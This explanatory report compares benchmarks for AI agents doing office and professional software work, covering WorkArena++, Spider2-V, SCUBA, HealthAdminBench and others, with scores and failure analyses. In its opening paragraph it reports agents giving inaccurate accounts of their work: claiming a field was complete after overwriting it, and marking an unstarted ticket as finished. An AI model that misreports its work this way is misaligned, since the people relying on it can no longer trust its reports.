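Agents also assumed work was complete when it wasn't. In one run, an agent creating a record for a new computer entered the serial number correctly, then looked for the "Cost center" field, which was behind another tab. It couldn't find it, so it typed "IT" over the serial number. It then opened the right tab and noted in its reasoning that the serial number was complete. In a level 3 run, an agent read a ticket asking it to create a record, mistook the details in the ticket for work already done, and marked the ticket as complete.

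A third kind of failure was repetition. One agent was supposed to order a loaner laptop but couldn't open the hardware section of the catalogue. It clicked the search bar, which neither changed the page nor produced an error, and kept clicking there until the run ended.

According to the paper, most failures come from planning and reasoning rather than from operating the interface. But it gives no counts, and many of its published examples are interface problems, such as a hidden tab, a folded menu and an identifier with a missing letter. The original WorkArena results also suggest that interface problems cause many failures. GPT-4o never managed to filter a list there, and many level 2 workflows start with a filter, so an agent without that skill would fail most of them, however well it planned.

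### Scores since 2024

The table lists later results. All the agents worked through BrowserGym and were versions of GenericAgent, its standard agent. They all read the accessibility tree, and only Lù and Reddy's set-up also used screenshots.

| Source | Model | Step limit | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o | 50 | 3.0% | 0% |
| *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, 2024 | GPT-4o, newer version | 50 | 8.5% | – |
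| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 39.1% | 0.4% |
| jaiswala, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 40.4% | – |
| | GPT-5 mini | 50 | 47.7% | – |
| | GPT-5 | 50 (level 3: 100) | 69.4% | 11.5% |
| Lù and Reddy, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 40.0% | – |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 41.6% | – |

Agents went from failing almost all Level 2 tasks to solving most of them in about a year. The jump to 39.1% came with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to use computers. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem* suggests that GPT-4o made its smaller gain because the newer version either reasons better or had seen parts of the public benchmark in training. Any later model in the table could also have seen parts of it.

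The two Gemini scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's, because Lù and Reddy used a different selection of 185 instances. Of these, 57 were dashboard tasks, which start with reading a chart, and every model scored 0% on them. The models' limitations are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.5% of the chart questions at level 1 and GPT-4o had completed a couple of level 2 chart tasks in 2024. A problem in the set-up, such as a page that didn't load properly, seems at least as likely. Without the dashboard tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's score would be about 60%.

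No score at either level seems to be public for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a different set of web tasks with the same limit of 50 steps, each of these two models solved 62.3% using its maker's coding agent, while the best GenericAgent set-ups solved 30.3% with other models. Because both the model and the harness differ, the comparison can't separate their effects. Still, GenericAgent may not get the most out of a model, in which case the WorkArena++ scores understate what even the tested models can do.

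### What a score near zero can show

If an agent fails all 235 instances, its true success rate on such tasks is probably below about 1.3%, the upper end of the 95% interval. This result is firm for that agent under the limits it was given, but whether it also shows that the model couldn't do the work depends on how much those limits hindered the agent.

The oracle scripts finish most of the instances within 50 steps, so Boisvert and colleagues judged that limit sufficient, though some instances need more. But the limit can't explain most of the failures at level 3. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs at that level averaged 25 steps, so at most half of them can have reached 50. The others must have ended for another reason, such as the agent stopping as if it had finished. The same agent succeeded far more often at level 2, where its runs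 averaged nearly 34 steps. GPT-5 had 100 steps at level 3 and still failed almost nine times out of ten.

The limit on page text is harder to rule out as a cause of failure. As in the original WorkArena, the harness cut long pages to fit a limit of 40,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 8,000 for Llama 3, so an agent could miss a record at the bottom of a long list. Boisvert and colleagues tested the effect with a Llama 3 agent on level 1 and found none. The agent scored 17.9% with 130,000 tokens and 18.2% with 13,000. They warn that this may not hold for longer tasks, and an effect is also harder to detect with an agent that fails four-fifths of the easy tasks. GPT-5 scored 69.4% at level 2 with the same 40,000 tokens as GPT-4o, so the cut can't have been the main obstacle for GPT-4o at that level.

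The checker also gives no credit for partial success. An agent that finds the article, applies all the rules and forgets to press "Update" scores zero, as does one that closes the ticket immediately. This hardly matters for the 2024 agents, because Boisvert and colleagues report that those agents failed in the first steps of level 3.

GPT-5 solved 163 of 235 instances with the steps listed and only 27 when it had to start from a ticket. It may have been able to carry out a procedure but not to find and follow one by itself. It may also have left its tickets unsaved, as the human participants did, and that one missing click could account for many of the failures. The success rates alone can't show which it was. Somebody would have to read the runs, or score the workflow and the closing of the ticket separately.

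## Work across professional data tools: Spider2-V, and how its design differs from WorkArena's

The volunteers who attempted WorkArena++ learned enough of ServiceNow in half an hour to solve 93.9% of the workflows. Few people could learn the software in Spider2-V that quickly. A professional-tool task requires a specialist's program and its vocabulary, and often several such programs at once. One task in Spider2-V, for example, is to "materialize" one "asset" in a program called Dagster and leave the other assets alone. An asset is a piece of data that Dagster keeps up to date, such as a table, and materializing it means running the code that computes and stores it. Somebody who doesn't know these terms can't start the task, even if they are good at finding their way around menus.

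Cao and colleagues took most of their tasks from data engineering, the work of collecting an organisation's data, cleaning it and delivering it on time to the people who use it. The agent works on a full desktop adapted from OSWorld and can both click through programs and write code.

### The tools of a data pipeline

Suppose a shop wants a sales chart that updates every morning, and its orders and advertising costs are in two different systems. Airbyte copies the data from both on a schedule to one destination, such as BigQuery, Google's cloud data warehouse. BigQuery stores very large tables and answers queries written in SQL, the standard language for databases. dbt runs SQL files that turn the raw tables into clean ones, and tests the results. Superset draws charts and dashboards from the clean tables. Airflow starts each step at the right time and in the right order, and records whether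 it worked. Dagster does much the same job as Airflow.

The 20 applications in Spider2-V also include Snowflake (a competitor of BigQuery), several smaller databases, the notebook program JupyterLab and ServiceNow. The "Excel" tasks use LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program. An agent needs only graphical interfaces for 186 of the 494 tasks, only a command line or code editor for 28, and both for the other 280.

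Spider2-V tasks involve 2.5 applications on average, but some involve many more. In one, the agent has to move a workflow from Airflow to Dagster, following the requirements in a text file. It must then start the Dagster server and the schedule, and test that the job succeeds. The whole task uses six programs, including a database, a code editor and a browser.

### Scheduling a dbt project in Airflow

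Another task is to make Airflow run "jaffle-shop", an open-source sample dbt project, at 10:00 every morning. Before the agent starts, a setup script copies a half-finished Airflow project into the virtual machine and launches Airflow's web server. It also opens the programs an engineer would have open and logs in to Airflow.

In Airflow, a workflow is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of steps that never loops back, so each step can wait for the ones before it. A dbt project also contains several steps, because each SQL file builds one table and some tables depend on others. The agent has to complete the DAG's definition so that Airflow runs the parts of the dbt project as separate steps. It also has to set the schedule, which can be written in a compact notation where "0 10 * * *" means minute 0 of hour 10 every day.

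When the agent signals that it has finished, the checker triggers the workflow and reads Airflow's logs to determine whether the run succeeded. It then uses Airflow's own commands to look up the workflow's steps, status and schedule, and compares them with the correct ones. A wrong path in the workflow file would fail the first check, and a schedule set for 10 in the evening would fail the second.

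### How the annotators turned tutorials into tasks

The Airflow task began as an official tutorial, as most of the others did. Ten annotators with computer science backgrounds built the tasks in six steps:

1. They collected 217 links, mostly to tutorials on the official websites of the tools.
2. An annotator chose a tutorial, carried it out in the virtual machine and noted its key steps. The Airflow tutorial had five.
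3. The annotator picked a few of those steps and wrote two instructions. The abstract one gives only the goal, and the verbose one explains how to reach it step by step.
4. The annotator wrote the setup script.
5. The annotator wrote a checker, or adapted one.
6. Two other annotators tested the task. They checked that it reflected real use, that the two instructions matched and that the setup produced the same state every time. They also checked that the checker accepted harmless variations and gave zero when they made deliberate mistakes.

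Cao and colleagues estimate that each Spider2-V task took about four hours to create, or roughly a year of full-time work for the whole set. A WorkArena template, once written, can produce a thousand instances. Spider2-V also lacks oracle scripts like WorkArena's, so someone has to follow its verbose instructions by hand to find tasks that an update has broken.

In the third step, annotators had to change at least two details of the tutorial so that an agent couldn't pass by repeating a page it had seen in training. For the Airflow task, they replaced the tutorial's dbt project with jaffle-shop and added the 10:00 schedule. This probably stops word-for-word copying, but an agent that remembers the tutorial still knows most of the procedure. That's realistic to some extent, since engineers also learn from tutorials. A larger limitation is that tutorials start from clean data and a working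 installation, whereas much of an engineer's day is spent fixing pipelines that broke overnight.

Spider2-V's 494 tasks apparently consist of 247 jobs, each worded in two ways. Exactly half of the tasks have abstract instructions and half have verbose ones, and the published counts of tasks at each difficulty level, with and without accounts, and for each kind of interface are all even. The 247 jobs are still far more than WorkArena's 33 tasks.

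### Starting states, checkers and documents

Each task begins from one of 170 starting states. Setup scripts produce these by copying files, opening programs, running other scripts, logging in through an automated browser and sending commands to cloud services. Cao and colleagues also wrote 151 evaluation scripts, which compare files, look up settings or run what the agent built, as in the Airflow task. One task asks the agent to query a public BigQuery dataset to find how many bike stations in Austin are active, and a script checks the result by comparing files. If the right answer to such a question changes over time, the script can fetch the latest one from the internet.

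The 170 tasks that need a real account use BigQuery, Snowflake, ServiceNow or the cloud version of dbt. Free trials and test accounts are enough, but testers have to register for them and enter the credentials themselves. The project also lists the 324 tasks that need no account, so testers can run only those, but the resulting score isn't comparable with a full one.

Cao and colleagues also gave agents documentation, because even senior engineers look things up. They downloaded 21,239 pages from the tools' websites and kept 11,231. Most of the rejected pages came from Dagster's site, where they kept only 332 of 10,065 because so many links led to unreleased versions and returned errors. For each task, a search program finds the four passages most similar to the instruction, each up to 512 tokens long, and adds them to the prompt. The documentation covers about nine tools but not ServiceNow.

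Spider2-V also tested three formats for the documents on 130 tasks. The success rate was 16.92% with plain text and 15.38% with each of the other two, a difference of two tasks.

### Results from 2024

The agents saw a screenshot with numbered marks and an accessibility tree cut to 5,000 tokens. They also received the last three turns, any error messages from failed actions and the retrieved documents. They had 15 turns and one hour, but could send several actions in a turn.

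GPT-4V completed 14.0% of the tasks and GPT-4o 13.8%, a difference of one task. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 9.1% and Claude 3 Opus 8.1%. Three models that couldn't process images and relied on the accessibility tree each completed 2.0% or less. All of these models are now several generations old. The table gives GPT-4o's results by task group.

| Group of tasks | Tasks | GPT-4o's success rate |
|---|---|---|
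| Easy (up to 5 actions) | 98 | 38.8% |
| Medium (6 to 15 actions) | 310 | 9.7% |
| Hard (more than 15 actions) | 86 | 1.2% |
| Abstract instruction | 247 | 11.3% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 247 | 16.2% |
| Graphical interface only | 186 | 20.1% |
| Command line only | 28 | 7.1% |
| Both interfaces | 280 | 10.6% |
| No account needed | 324 | 15.6% |
| Real account needed | 170 | 10.6% |

**Length.** The difficulty levels come from the number of actions in the step-by-step instruction, and the results fit a very simple model. Suppose that each action has the same probability $q$ of going right and that one wrong action ruins the task. A task of $n$ actions then succeeds with probability $q^n$. Easy tasks average 4.0 actions, so a success rate of 38.8% gives

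$$q = 0.388^{1/4} \approx 0.79$$

Medium tasks average 9.6 actions, and $0.79^{9.6}$ is about 10%. Hard tasks average 22.0 actions, and $0.79^{22}$ is about 0.6%. GPT-4o's actual success rates were 9.7% and 1.2%, the latter a single success in 86 tasks. The close fit may be partly luck, because the calculation uses only average lengths and longer tasks can be harder in other ways. But the assumption that one error usually makes the task fail matches what Cao and colleagues saw in the failed runs. When agents misjudged the position of a button, they opened the wrong window and couldn't get back.

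Step-by-step instructions remove the need to plan, yet they gave GPT-4o only 12 more successes in 247 tasks. A gain that small could be chance for one model, but GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude each gained between five and six percentage points as well, so the instructions probably did help. Even with every step given, GPT-4o failed more than four-fifths of the tasks, so most of its trouble was in carrying out the steps. Cao and colleagues call this a weakness in "action grounding", meaning the translation of an intended step into the right click at the right place.

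Cao and colleagues conclude that graphical tasks are easier than command-line tasks. Their suggested reasons are that companies design graphical interfaces to spare users from coding, and that screenshots and accessibility trees suit such interfaces. The evidence for this conclusion is weak because there were only 28 command-line tasks. GPT-4o passed 2 of them, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. The agent also had to find the terminal on the screen and type into it with a simulated keyboard, so we can infer very little from the result about terminal agents, which don't use the screen. There is stronger evidence that graphical tasks are easier than the 280 tasks that need both interfaces. The agent has to succeed in both interfaces on those tasks, which may also be longer.

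On a subset of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 4.2% from screenshots alone and 12.6% from the accessibility tree alone. The tree gives the exact coordinates of each element, so the model could copy a position instead of estimating it from the picture. Adding the screenshot to the tree lowered the score slightly, to 11.4%, but adding numbered marks that linked the two raised it to 15.6%. Without the marks, the model presumably had trouble matching a line in the tree to a place in the picture.

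Agents had similar difficulties with the spreadsheet tasks. To apply a formula to a whole column, for example, an agent has to drag from the corner of one small cell. GPT-4o completed 10.1% of the tasks in this category.

Error messages also helped a little. In one example, an agent wrote code to click element 343, although it had just defined element 34. The code crashed and nothing changed on the screen. Without an error message, an agent tends to repeat the same action.

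GPT-4o did five points worse on tasks that need a real account, which Cao and colleagues attribute to fuller menus, network delays and unexpected pop-ups on live cloud services. The gap is modest, and for Gemini it was only half a point. But a local copy of the software removes delays and pop-ups, so a test without real accounts could overestimate how well an agent would do at a company that uses cloud services.

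One successful run required specialist knowledge of schedule notation as well as familiarity with the menus. In a recording on the website of Cao and colleagues, GPT-4o changes an Airbyte transfer to run at 6 p.m. every day. After seven clicks through the settings, the agent types "0 18 * * *", which is correct in the usual cron notation. Airbyte uses a variant called Quartz, which starts with a field for seconds. On its next turn, the agent replaces the text with "0 0 18 * * ?" and then finishes the task.

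### Scores since 2024

There seem to be no public scores for models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every entry on the project's leaderboard dates from June 2024, and in November 2025 Cao and colleagues' code repository still listed only the 2024 models.

The latest results are apparently from *Learn-by-interact* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2025). With a plain agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 8.3%. Su and colleagues then gave the agents examples from practice runs. To produce these, a language model read the tools' documentation, invented tasks and attempted them. Many attempts went wrong, so the model wrote a new instruction for each stretch of a run, describing what the agent had done. A failed attempt to schedule a transfer might become a correct example of opening the transfer's settings. During the test, the agent received the examples that best matched its situation.

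These examples roughly doubled the scores, to 16.6% for Claude and 16.4% for Gemini. Passages from the documentation raised Claude's score only to 9.2%. On WorkArena, too, hints from records of earlier runs helped agents much more than hints from ServiceNow's manuals did.

The lack of newer scores probably has more to do with the trouble of registering accounts with four vendors and keeping hand-made tasks working than with cost. In June 2024, running GPT-4o took 8.7 minutes and cost $1.64 per task, or about $810 for the full set. The programs inside the virtual machine are also frozen at their 2024 versions, so a new model may rely on menus and commands that don't match them.

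The 2024 scores are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The best models have passed 80% on the cleaned-up version of OSWorld, whose environment Spider2-V uses. More recently, *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same data tools, with 100 tasks that consist of building a pipeline with Airbyte, Snowflake and dbt. The agents wrote configuration files and SQL instead of clicking, and had to load the data before transforming it into the requested tables.

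With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent loaded the data correctly in 37% of tasks and built 1% of the final tables. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same harness, it loaded the data correctly in 96% of tasks and built 46 of the 203 final tables (22.66%). Zanoli and colleagues examined the failures and found many faults in the benchmark, such as checkers that rejected a correct value in a different format. After they corrected these faults, the same agent built 32.51% of the tables.

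A model that is now well behind the leading ones had thus largely solved tool setup for this kind of pipeline. Writing the transformations was much harder, even after the corrections. These percentages can't be read as estimates for Spider2-V, because the agents never had to find a button on a screen, but they make it unlikely that unfamiliar tools like Airbyte would hold back a current model for long.

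### Spider 2.0 is a different benchmark

Spider2-V is easy to confuse with *Spider 2.0* (2024), a benchmark from the same research group that has many newer scores. *Spider 2.0* tests text-to-SQL, in which a system writes a database query to answer a question in English, without clicking through any software. The tasks are hard because the databases often have more than 1,000 columns and the queries often run to more than 100 lines. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the original tasks, compared with 91.2% on *Spider 1.0*, the group's earlier test.

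According to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* website, the most popular version has 547 questions on Snowflake databases. An agent with GPT-4o scored 12.98% on it, coincidentally close to its 13.8% on Spider2-V. By May 2026 the best system had reached 90.31%, so a reader who confused the names could easily but wrongly conclude that agents had gone from 14% to 90% on Spider2-V. A smaller version of Spider 2.0 is closer to Spider2-V. It has 68 tasks in which the agent works on a whole dbt project, but it also involves only code.

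The 90% score is doubtful. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 62.8% of the Snowflake examples they audited. They had reference queries for only 121 of the 547 questions, so the error rate may differ for the rest. If the rate is similar, a system that scores 90% has presumably matched many faulty answers.

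### Three designs side by side

The table compares the designs of WorkArena by Drouin and colleagues, WorkArena++ by Boisvert and colleagues and Spider2-V by Cao and colleagues.

| | WorkArena | WorkArena++ | Spider2-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | ServiceNow in a browser | ServiceNow in a browser | 20 applications on a desktop |
| Source of the tasks | What new ServiceNow employees learn | Combinations of WorkArena's operations | Mostly official tutorials |
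| Size | 33 tasks, 19,912 instances | 341 workflows at two levels | 494 tasks, apparently 247 jobs in two wordings |
| Runs in the usual test | 330 | 235 per level | 494 |
| Instruction | Every value to enter | The steps (level 2), or a ticket and an article (level 3) | Only the goal, or every step |
| Checker | Queries the database or inspects the page | The same, for each step or the final result | Compares files, looks up settings or runs the result |
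| Accounts | A ServiceNow test instance | The same, with a new user for each run | Real accounts with four vendors for 170 tasks |
| Limit in 2024 | 15 steps | 50 steps | 15 turns of one or more actions, and one hour |
| Text GPT-4o could read | 40,000 tokens in total | 40,000 tokens in total | 5,000 tokens of accessibility tree, plus documents |
| Human success rate | – | 93.9% | – |
| GPT-4o in 2024 | 42.7% | 3.0% (level 2), 0% (level 3) | 13.8% |

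GPT-4o scored 43% on WorkArena and 14% on Spider2-V. Both tests used the same version of the model, released in May 2024, so the model can't explain the gap. The kind of work may explain it, but the tests also differ in almost every other row of the table, so the scores alone don't show that GPT-4o found data engineering three times as hard as IT support.

Spider2-V's ServiceNow tasks give an idea of how much those rows matter. Spider2-V took some of its material from WorkArena, and the models' percentages in its ServiceNow category are consistent with a total of 58 tasks. That is exactly twice the 29 tasks in WorkArena's preprint, so the category is probably those same tasks in two wordings. GPT-4o completed 13.8% of them, compared with about 116 of 290 runs, or 40%, in WorkArena, excluding the dashboard tasks added later.

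GPT-4o apparently scored about 26 points lower on Spider2-V than on very similar work in WorkArena. Chance can't account for this, since the standard error on 58 tasks is about 4.5 points. The likely causes are differences in set-up. In WorkArena, the agent had room for up to eight times as much page text and clicked elements by identifier inside a browser. In Spider2-V, it worked on a whole desktop, and its document store had nothing on ServiceNow, so the retrieved passages were about other programs. Spider2-V's abstract wording may also have left out details that WorkArena's instructions include.

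The mix of tasks also affects the overall score. GPT-4o completed 38.8% of Spider2-V's easy tasks, close to its WorkArena score. If Cao and colleagues had included more tasks of four or five actions and fewer of ten, the overall score would have been much higher. WorkArena's score depends in the same way on its many catalogue tasks.

The 42.7% therefore estimates how often GPT-4o could carry out one fully specified operation in ServiceNow when it read the page as text. The 13.8% estimates how often it could bring a specialist's program to a required state on a desktop within 15 turns, on tasks that mostly needed 6 to 15 actions. Spider2-V's tasks are closer to whole pieces of professional work, so a high score on them would mean more. A low score is harder to interpret, because Cao and colleagues didn't measure how many of the tasks a data engineer would complete under the same conditions.

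## Tasks in customer records, accounting, health administration and design software

An agent scores zero on a Spider2-V task whether it fails because it misses a button or because it doesn't know what a Dagster asset is. In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed similar tests for customer records, accounting, hospital paperwork and engineering design. Scores on these newer tests combine three things that an agent may have or lack.

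Interface skill is the ability to find the right controls and operate them. Knowledge of the field is what people in a profession know wherever they work, for example that a bolt needs a little room to turn in its nut. Knowledge of the organisation, such as which manager approves refunds, applies at only one employer. WorkArena tests little beyond interface skill. Spider2-V also requires knowledge of data engineering, and level 3 of WorkArena++ requires the agent to look up an invented company's procedures.

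### Business systems

Companies use customer relationship management (CRM) software to track their customers, sales and support cases. In *SCUBA*, Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on Salesforce, a widely used CRM platform made by their employer. They interviewed administrators, sales representatives and other Salesforce users, wrote 60 task templates from the answers and made five instructions from each. Earlier tests of Salesforce work, such as CRMArena, mostly had agents look up information.

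Many SCUBA tasks change the system's settings rather than a single record. In one, the agent creates a "territory model", which divides customers among sales teams by criteria such as "Industry equals Finance". If the territory feature is off, the agent must turn it on first. The task takes a person 31 steps on 8 pages. Another task is to add a field that counts the days until a deal closes and make it visible only to marketing users. A mistake in these settings could affect everyone who uses the system, unlike a wrong value in a WorkArena form, which spoils one record.

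GPT-5 had the best score, 51.3%, in a browser agent that received the page's text and a screenshot with numbered marks. The best screenshot-only agent, also using GPT-5, completed 39.0% of tasks. Part of the browser agent's lead comes from Dai and colleagues' changes to the code that reads the page. They had to rework it because the original version missed some types of element on Salesforce's pages, which made many tasks impossible. Two small open models that do well on OSWorld scored 2.7% and 0.7%, so skill with ordinary desktop programs evidently didn't carry over.

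*EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses six open-source business applications. Some are for enterprise resource planning (ERP), which combines a company's accounts with its purchasing and stock. Records in these systems depend on one another. For example, nobody can post an invoice until someone has approved the purchase order and checked the stock, so an agent can find the right button and still be unable to post the invoice.

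To create the tasks, a language model read the structure of each application's database and inferred what the tables were for and how they were connected. A program tested these connections with queries and kept those that returned data. The model then wrote task templates and database queries to check them, and the program filled in real values and ran the queries to make sure they worked. This produced 1,756 tasks with little expert labour, but according to *Anchor* (2026), most of them are requests for information, probably because the structure of a database shows which records exist but not why an employee would need to change them.

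Mo and colleagues trained the best agent, which completed 56.9% of the tasks, compared with 47.6% for GPT-4.1 and an estimated 85% for people. It was trained on instructions from the same kind of templates as the test tasks, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with the six applications.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) instead simulated a whole software firm by hand. Its 175 tasks include project management and financial analysis as well as programming, and language models play the agent's co-workers. An agent may have to ask a colleague for something it can't find in any file, which none of the tests in the previous sections required. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the firm uses Plane for projects, GitLab for code, RocketChat for messages and ownCloud for files. *Anchor* puts the construction time at roughly 3,000 hours, or about 17 hours per task, compared with four for Spider2-V.

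*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) also relied on experts. More than 160 engineers and specialists, assembled with a data company, wrote its 1,150 tasks in areas such as customer service, human resources and IT support. The agent chooses from 512 ready-made functions without seeing a screen, and it has to follow company rules in the system's instructions. In March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.4%. Claude Fable 5 leads at 51.1% on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, a separate implementation whose leaderboard includes models as recent as GPT-6.2. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, but the best model still fails about half of the tasks.

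Scores are much higher on *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, December 2026), a similar test from Salesforce. It has 555 tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and calls functions to change records. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 83.6% of them. One run failed even though the agent gave the right reply and called the right functions in the right order, because it processed a $15.50 checkout twice and left the customer's loyalty balance at 310 instead of 155.

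The tasks seem to be easier, however. In 320 of the 555 tasks, the checker requires at most one action, whereas the experts who solved the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks needed nine steps on average. The mix of tasks also matters. Customer support has 125 tasks, on which the sixteen tested systems averaged 56.4%, while sales has only 18, fewer than one might expect in a CRM test.

### Hospital paperwork and professional desktop programs

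Before a hospital in the United States gives certain treatments, it needs the insurer's approval, called prior authorization. An employee finds the diagnosis and supporting notes in the patient's record, fills in a form on the insurer's website, attaches the documents, submits the request and enters the result in the patient's record. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on three kinds of work: prior authorization, dealing with claims that an insurer has refused, and ordering medical equipment.

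Bedi and colleagues based the 135 tasks on more than 100 hours of watching staff at work and designed them with healthcare administrators. Two specialists then reviewed 40 of the tasks, corrected some of the terminology and pointed out missing steps, such as checks on a patient's eligibility. The work crosses between organisations, and sometimes the agent should stop. For example, it shouldn't send the equipment order if a required document is missing or invalid.

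Tasks have 12.6 checks on average, and an agent must pass every check to complete a task. Using their makers' own computer-use tools, GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of the individual checks but completed only 26.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most, 36.3%. With the harness that Bedi and colleagues built, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only about 15%, less than half its rate with Anthropic's tools.

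*ProSoftArena* (2026) uses desktop programs from other professions, including Photoshop for images, AutoCAD and SolidWorks for computer-aided design, ArcGIS for maps and NVivo for analysing interviews and other texts. Twelve experts created the 436 tasks from software manuals, tutorials and their own routine work. The tasks include 252 single operations, such as adjusting a picture's brightness, and 164 complete jobs within one program, such as drawing a standard badminton court in AutoCAD.

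The single operations took people 15 seconds on average, but the best agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 45.9% of them and 24.4% of the whole jobs. It failed all ten tasks that required several programs, but ten tasks are too few to show much, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten about one time in ten. Agents did best with R, a statistics program in which they can write a script instead of clicking through menus.

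Some of the checkers are poor measures of professional quality. For certain Photoshop tasks, a script passes the agent's picture if its pixels are close enough to those of the expected one. Dong and colleagues argue that existing tests measure whether an agent can operate professional software, but that almost none check whether the profession would accept the result. Three of them also worked on CADWorld, a test of long and precise work in CAD software, which their paper cites as a manuscript without giving scores.

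| Test | Software | Tasks | Source of the tasks | Checker | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCUBA, Dai and colleagues | Salesforce | 300 | Interviews with users | Queries Salesforce's programming interfaces | 51.3%, GPT-5, September 2025 |
| EntWorld, Mo and colleagues | Six open-source business applications | 1,756 | Generated from databases | Database queries | 56.9%, their own trained agent, January 2026 |
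| *ProSoftArena* | 13 desktop programs | 436 | Manuals, tutorials and experts' work | Scripts that inspect files and program settings | 45.9% of single operations and 24.4% of whole jobs, Claude 4 Sonnet, January 2026 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, Malay and colleagues | Rebuilt business systems, reached through functions | 1,150 | Written by specialists | Database queries | 37.4%, Claude Opus 4.5, March 2026 |
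| HealthAdminBench, Bedi and colleagues | Rebuilt patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service | 135 | Observation of hospital staff | Programs, with a language model for free text | 36.3%, Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 |
| CRM-Agent-Bench, Banerjee and colleagues | Rebuilt CRM systems, reached through functions | 555 | Workflows reviewed by experts, and public examples | Programs, with a language model for replies | 83.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash, December 2026 |

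These scores can't be used to rank the kinds of software by difficulty. Claude 4 Sonnet is several generations old, and a current model would presumably do much better with Photoshop or AutoCAD.

### A support case and a threaded bolt

In one EnterpriseOps-Gym task, the agent has to attach the right help article to a support case about Windows Server 2022 and email the customer a proposed solution. The company labels an attached article "suggested" if an automated search found it, "resolution" if it proved useful after the case was resolved, and "applied" otherwise. The agent found the case and attached an article, but wrongly labeled it "resolution". It also didn't send the email, because the case didn't show the customer's address. The agent could have found the address by looking up the case's contact in the user records.

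The missing email resulted from the agent's failure to find its way around the data. The wrong label was a different kind of mistake. The agent could operate the system, but it could not have worked out from general IT knowledge which label this company uses.

*CAD-bench* has 17 design tasks, including pairs of threaded parts and working gear trains. It was made to expose failures in which a part displays correctly and resembles the request but doesn't meet its mechanical requirements. For example, an agent might operate the CAD software without a mistake but give a nut's thread exactly the same dimensions as the bolt's. The parts would look perfect on the screen, but they would probably jam because real machining is never exact. Unlike the support agent, which a page of company rules might have helped, the design agent needs basic knowledge of mechanical engineering.

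Researchers can estimate which ability an agent lacks by supplying it and measuring how much the score improves. *ProSoftArena* gave agents working in ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules, short "knowledge cards" with molecular formulas and facts about the structures. All three models improved, especially on whole jobs. Claude gained the most and the open model Qwen gained relatively little, which suggests that Qwen's main difficulty was operating the program.

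Dai and colleagues instead gave agents a record of a person doing the same or a similar Salesforce task. The success rate of Claude 4 Sonnet, working from screenshots, rose from 27.0% to 47.7%, while that of the GPT-5 browser agent rose only from 51.3% to 53.9%. The comparison is approximate because the percentages with demonstrations are consistent with a set of 260 tasks, not the full 300. GPT-5 may already have known most of what the demonstrations could teach it, or they may not have addressed its remaining problems.

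In EnterpriseOps-Gym, step-by-step plans written by experts raised agents' scores by 14 to 35 points, while adding irrelevant functions to choose from made almost no difference. The agents could therefore mostly pick the right function once they knew what to do. But a plan combines knowledge of the field with the company's rules, so this result doesn't show which the agents lacked.

In HealthAdminBench, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 96.5% of the checks on finding information and 88.9% of those on filling in forms, but only 61.3% of those on clinical reasoning, such as noticing that a diagnosis doesn't match the procedure. Part of this gap could come from the order of the checks, since an agent that goes wrong early will also fail later ones.

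Knowledge of the organisation is the hardest of the three to test. A model can learn medicine or Salesforce's menus in training, but it can't know the rules of an invented company unless the researcher writes them down. The label rule in the support case, for example, was in the agent's instructions. These tests therefore measure whether an agent applies written rules, while real offices also have many unwritten ones. *World of Workflows* (2026) comes somewhat closer to a real office by using a ServiceNow system in which one change can set off others that the agent has to foresee.

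An agent may also not realise that it lacks some knowledge. In a small experiment in *ProSoftArena*, GPT-5 completed 26.7% of whole jobs in the code editor VS Code by itself. When an expert could watch and decide when to take over, it completed 73.3%, and the expert intervened about three times per job for a total of 48 seconds. When the agent had to ask for help, it asked only about once in every three jobs and completed 33.3%.

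### Live products and rebuilt copies

Dai and colleagues chose a live Salesforce test account because its pages are identical to those that customers use and anybody can sign up for one. Like other cloud software, it is hard to reset, because returning a Salesforce account to its original state means creating a new one. They instead saved the account's settings beforehand and, for each task, restored only those that the agent was supposed to change. An unexpected change elsewhere could presumably survive into the next run.

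Bedi and colleagues built four websites modelled on real products, including the patient-record system Epic, and filled them with invented patients. They couldn't realistically use hospital systems, because access is restricted, there is little public documentation and the records are sensitive. The copies check forms and enforce insurers' policies, so a missing field can block a request as it would in reality. The researchers left out two-step logins, session timeouts and CAPTCHAs to keep conditions the same for each run.

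Their copies are also easier to use because each button and field has a stable identifier that an agent can read, which real hospital and insurance websites usually don't offer. Agents generally did better with the text outline containing these identifiers than with screenshots. Bedi and colleagues therefore used screenshots for the main results, which makes those results more relevant to real hospitals. *CHI-Bench* (2026) points out that HealthAdminBench also lacks a separate library of medical policies for the agent to study and live conversation with a patient or another professional.

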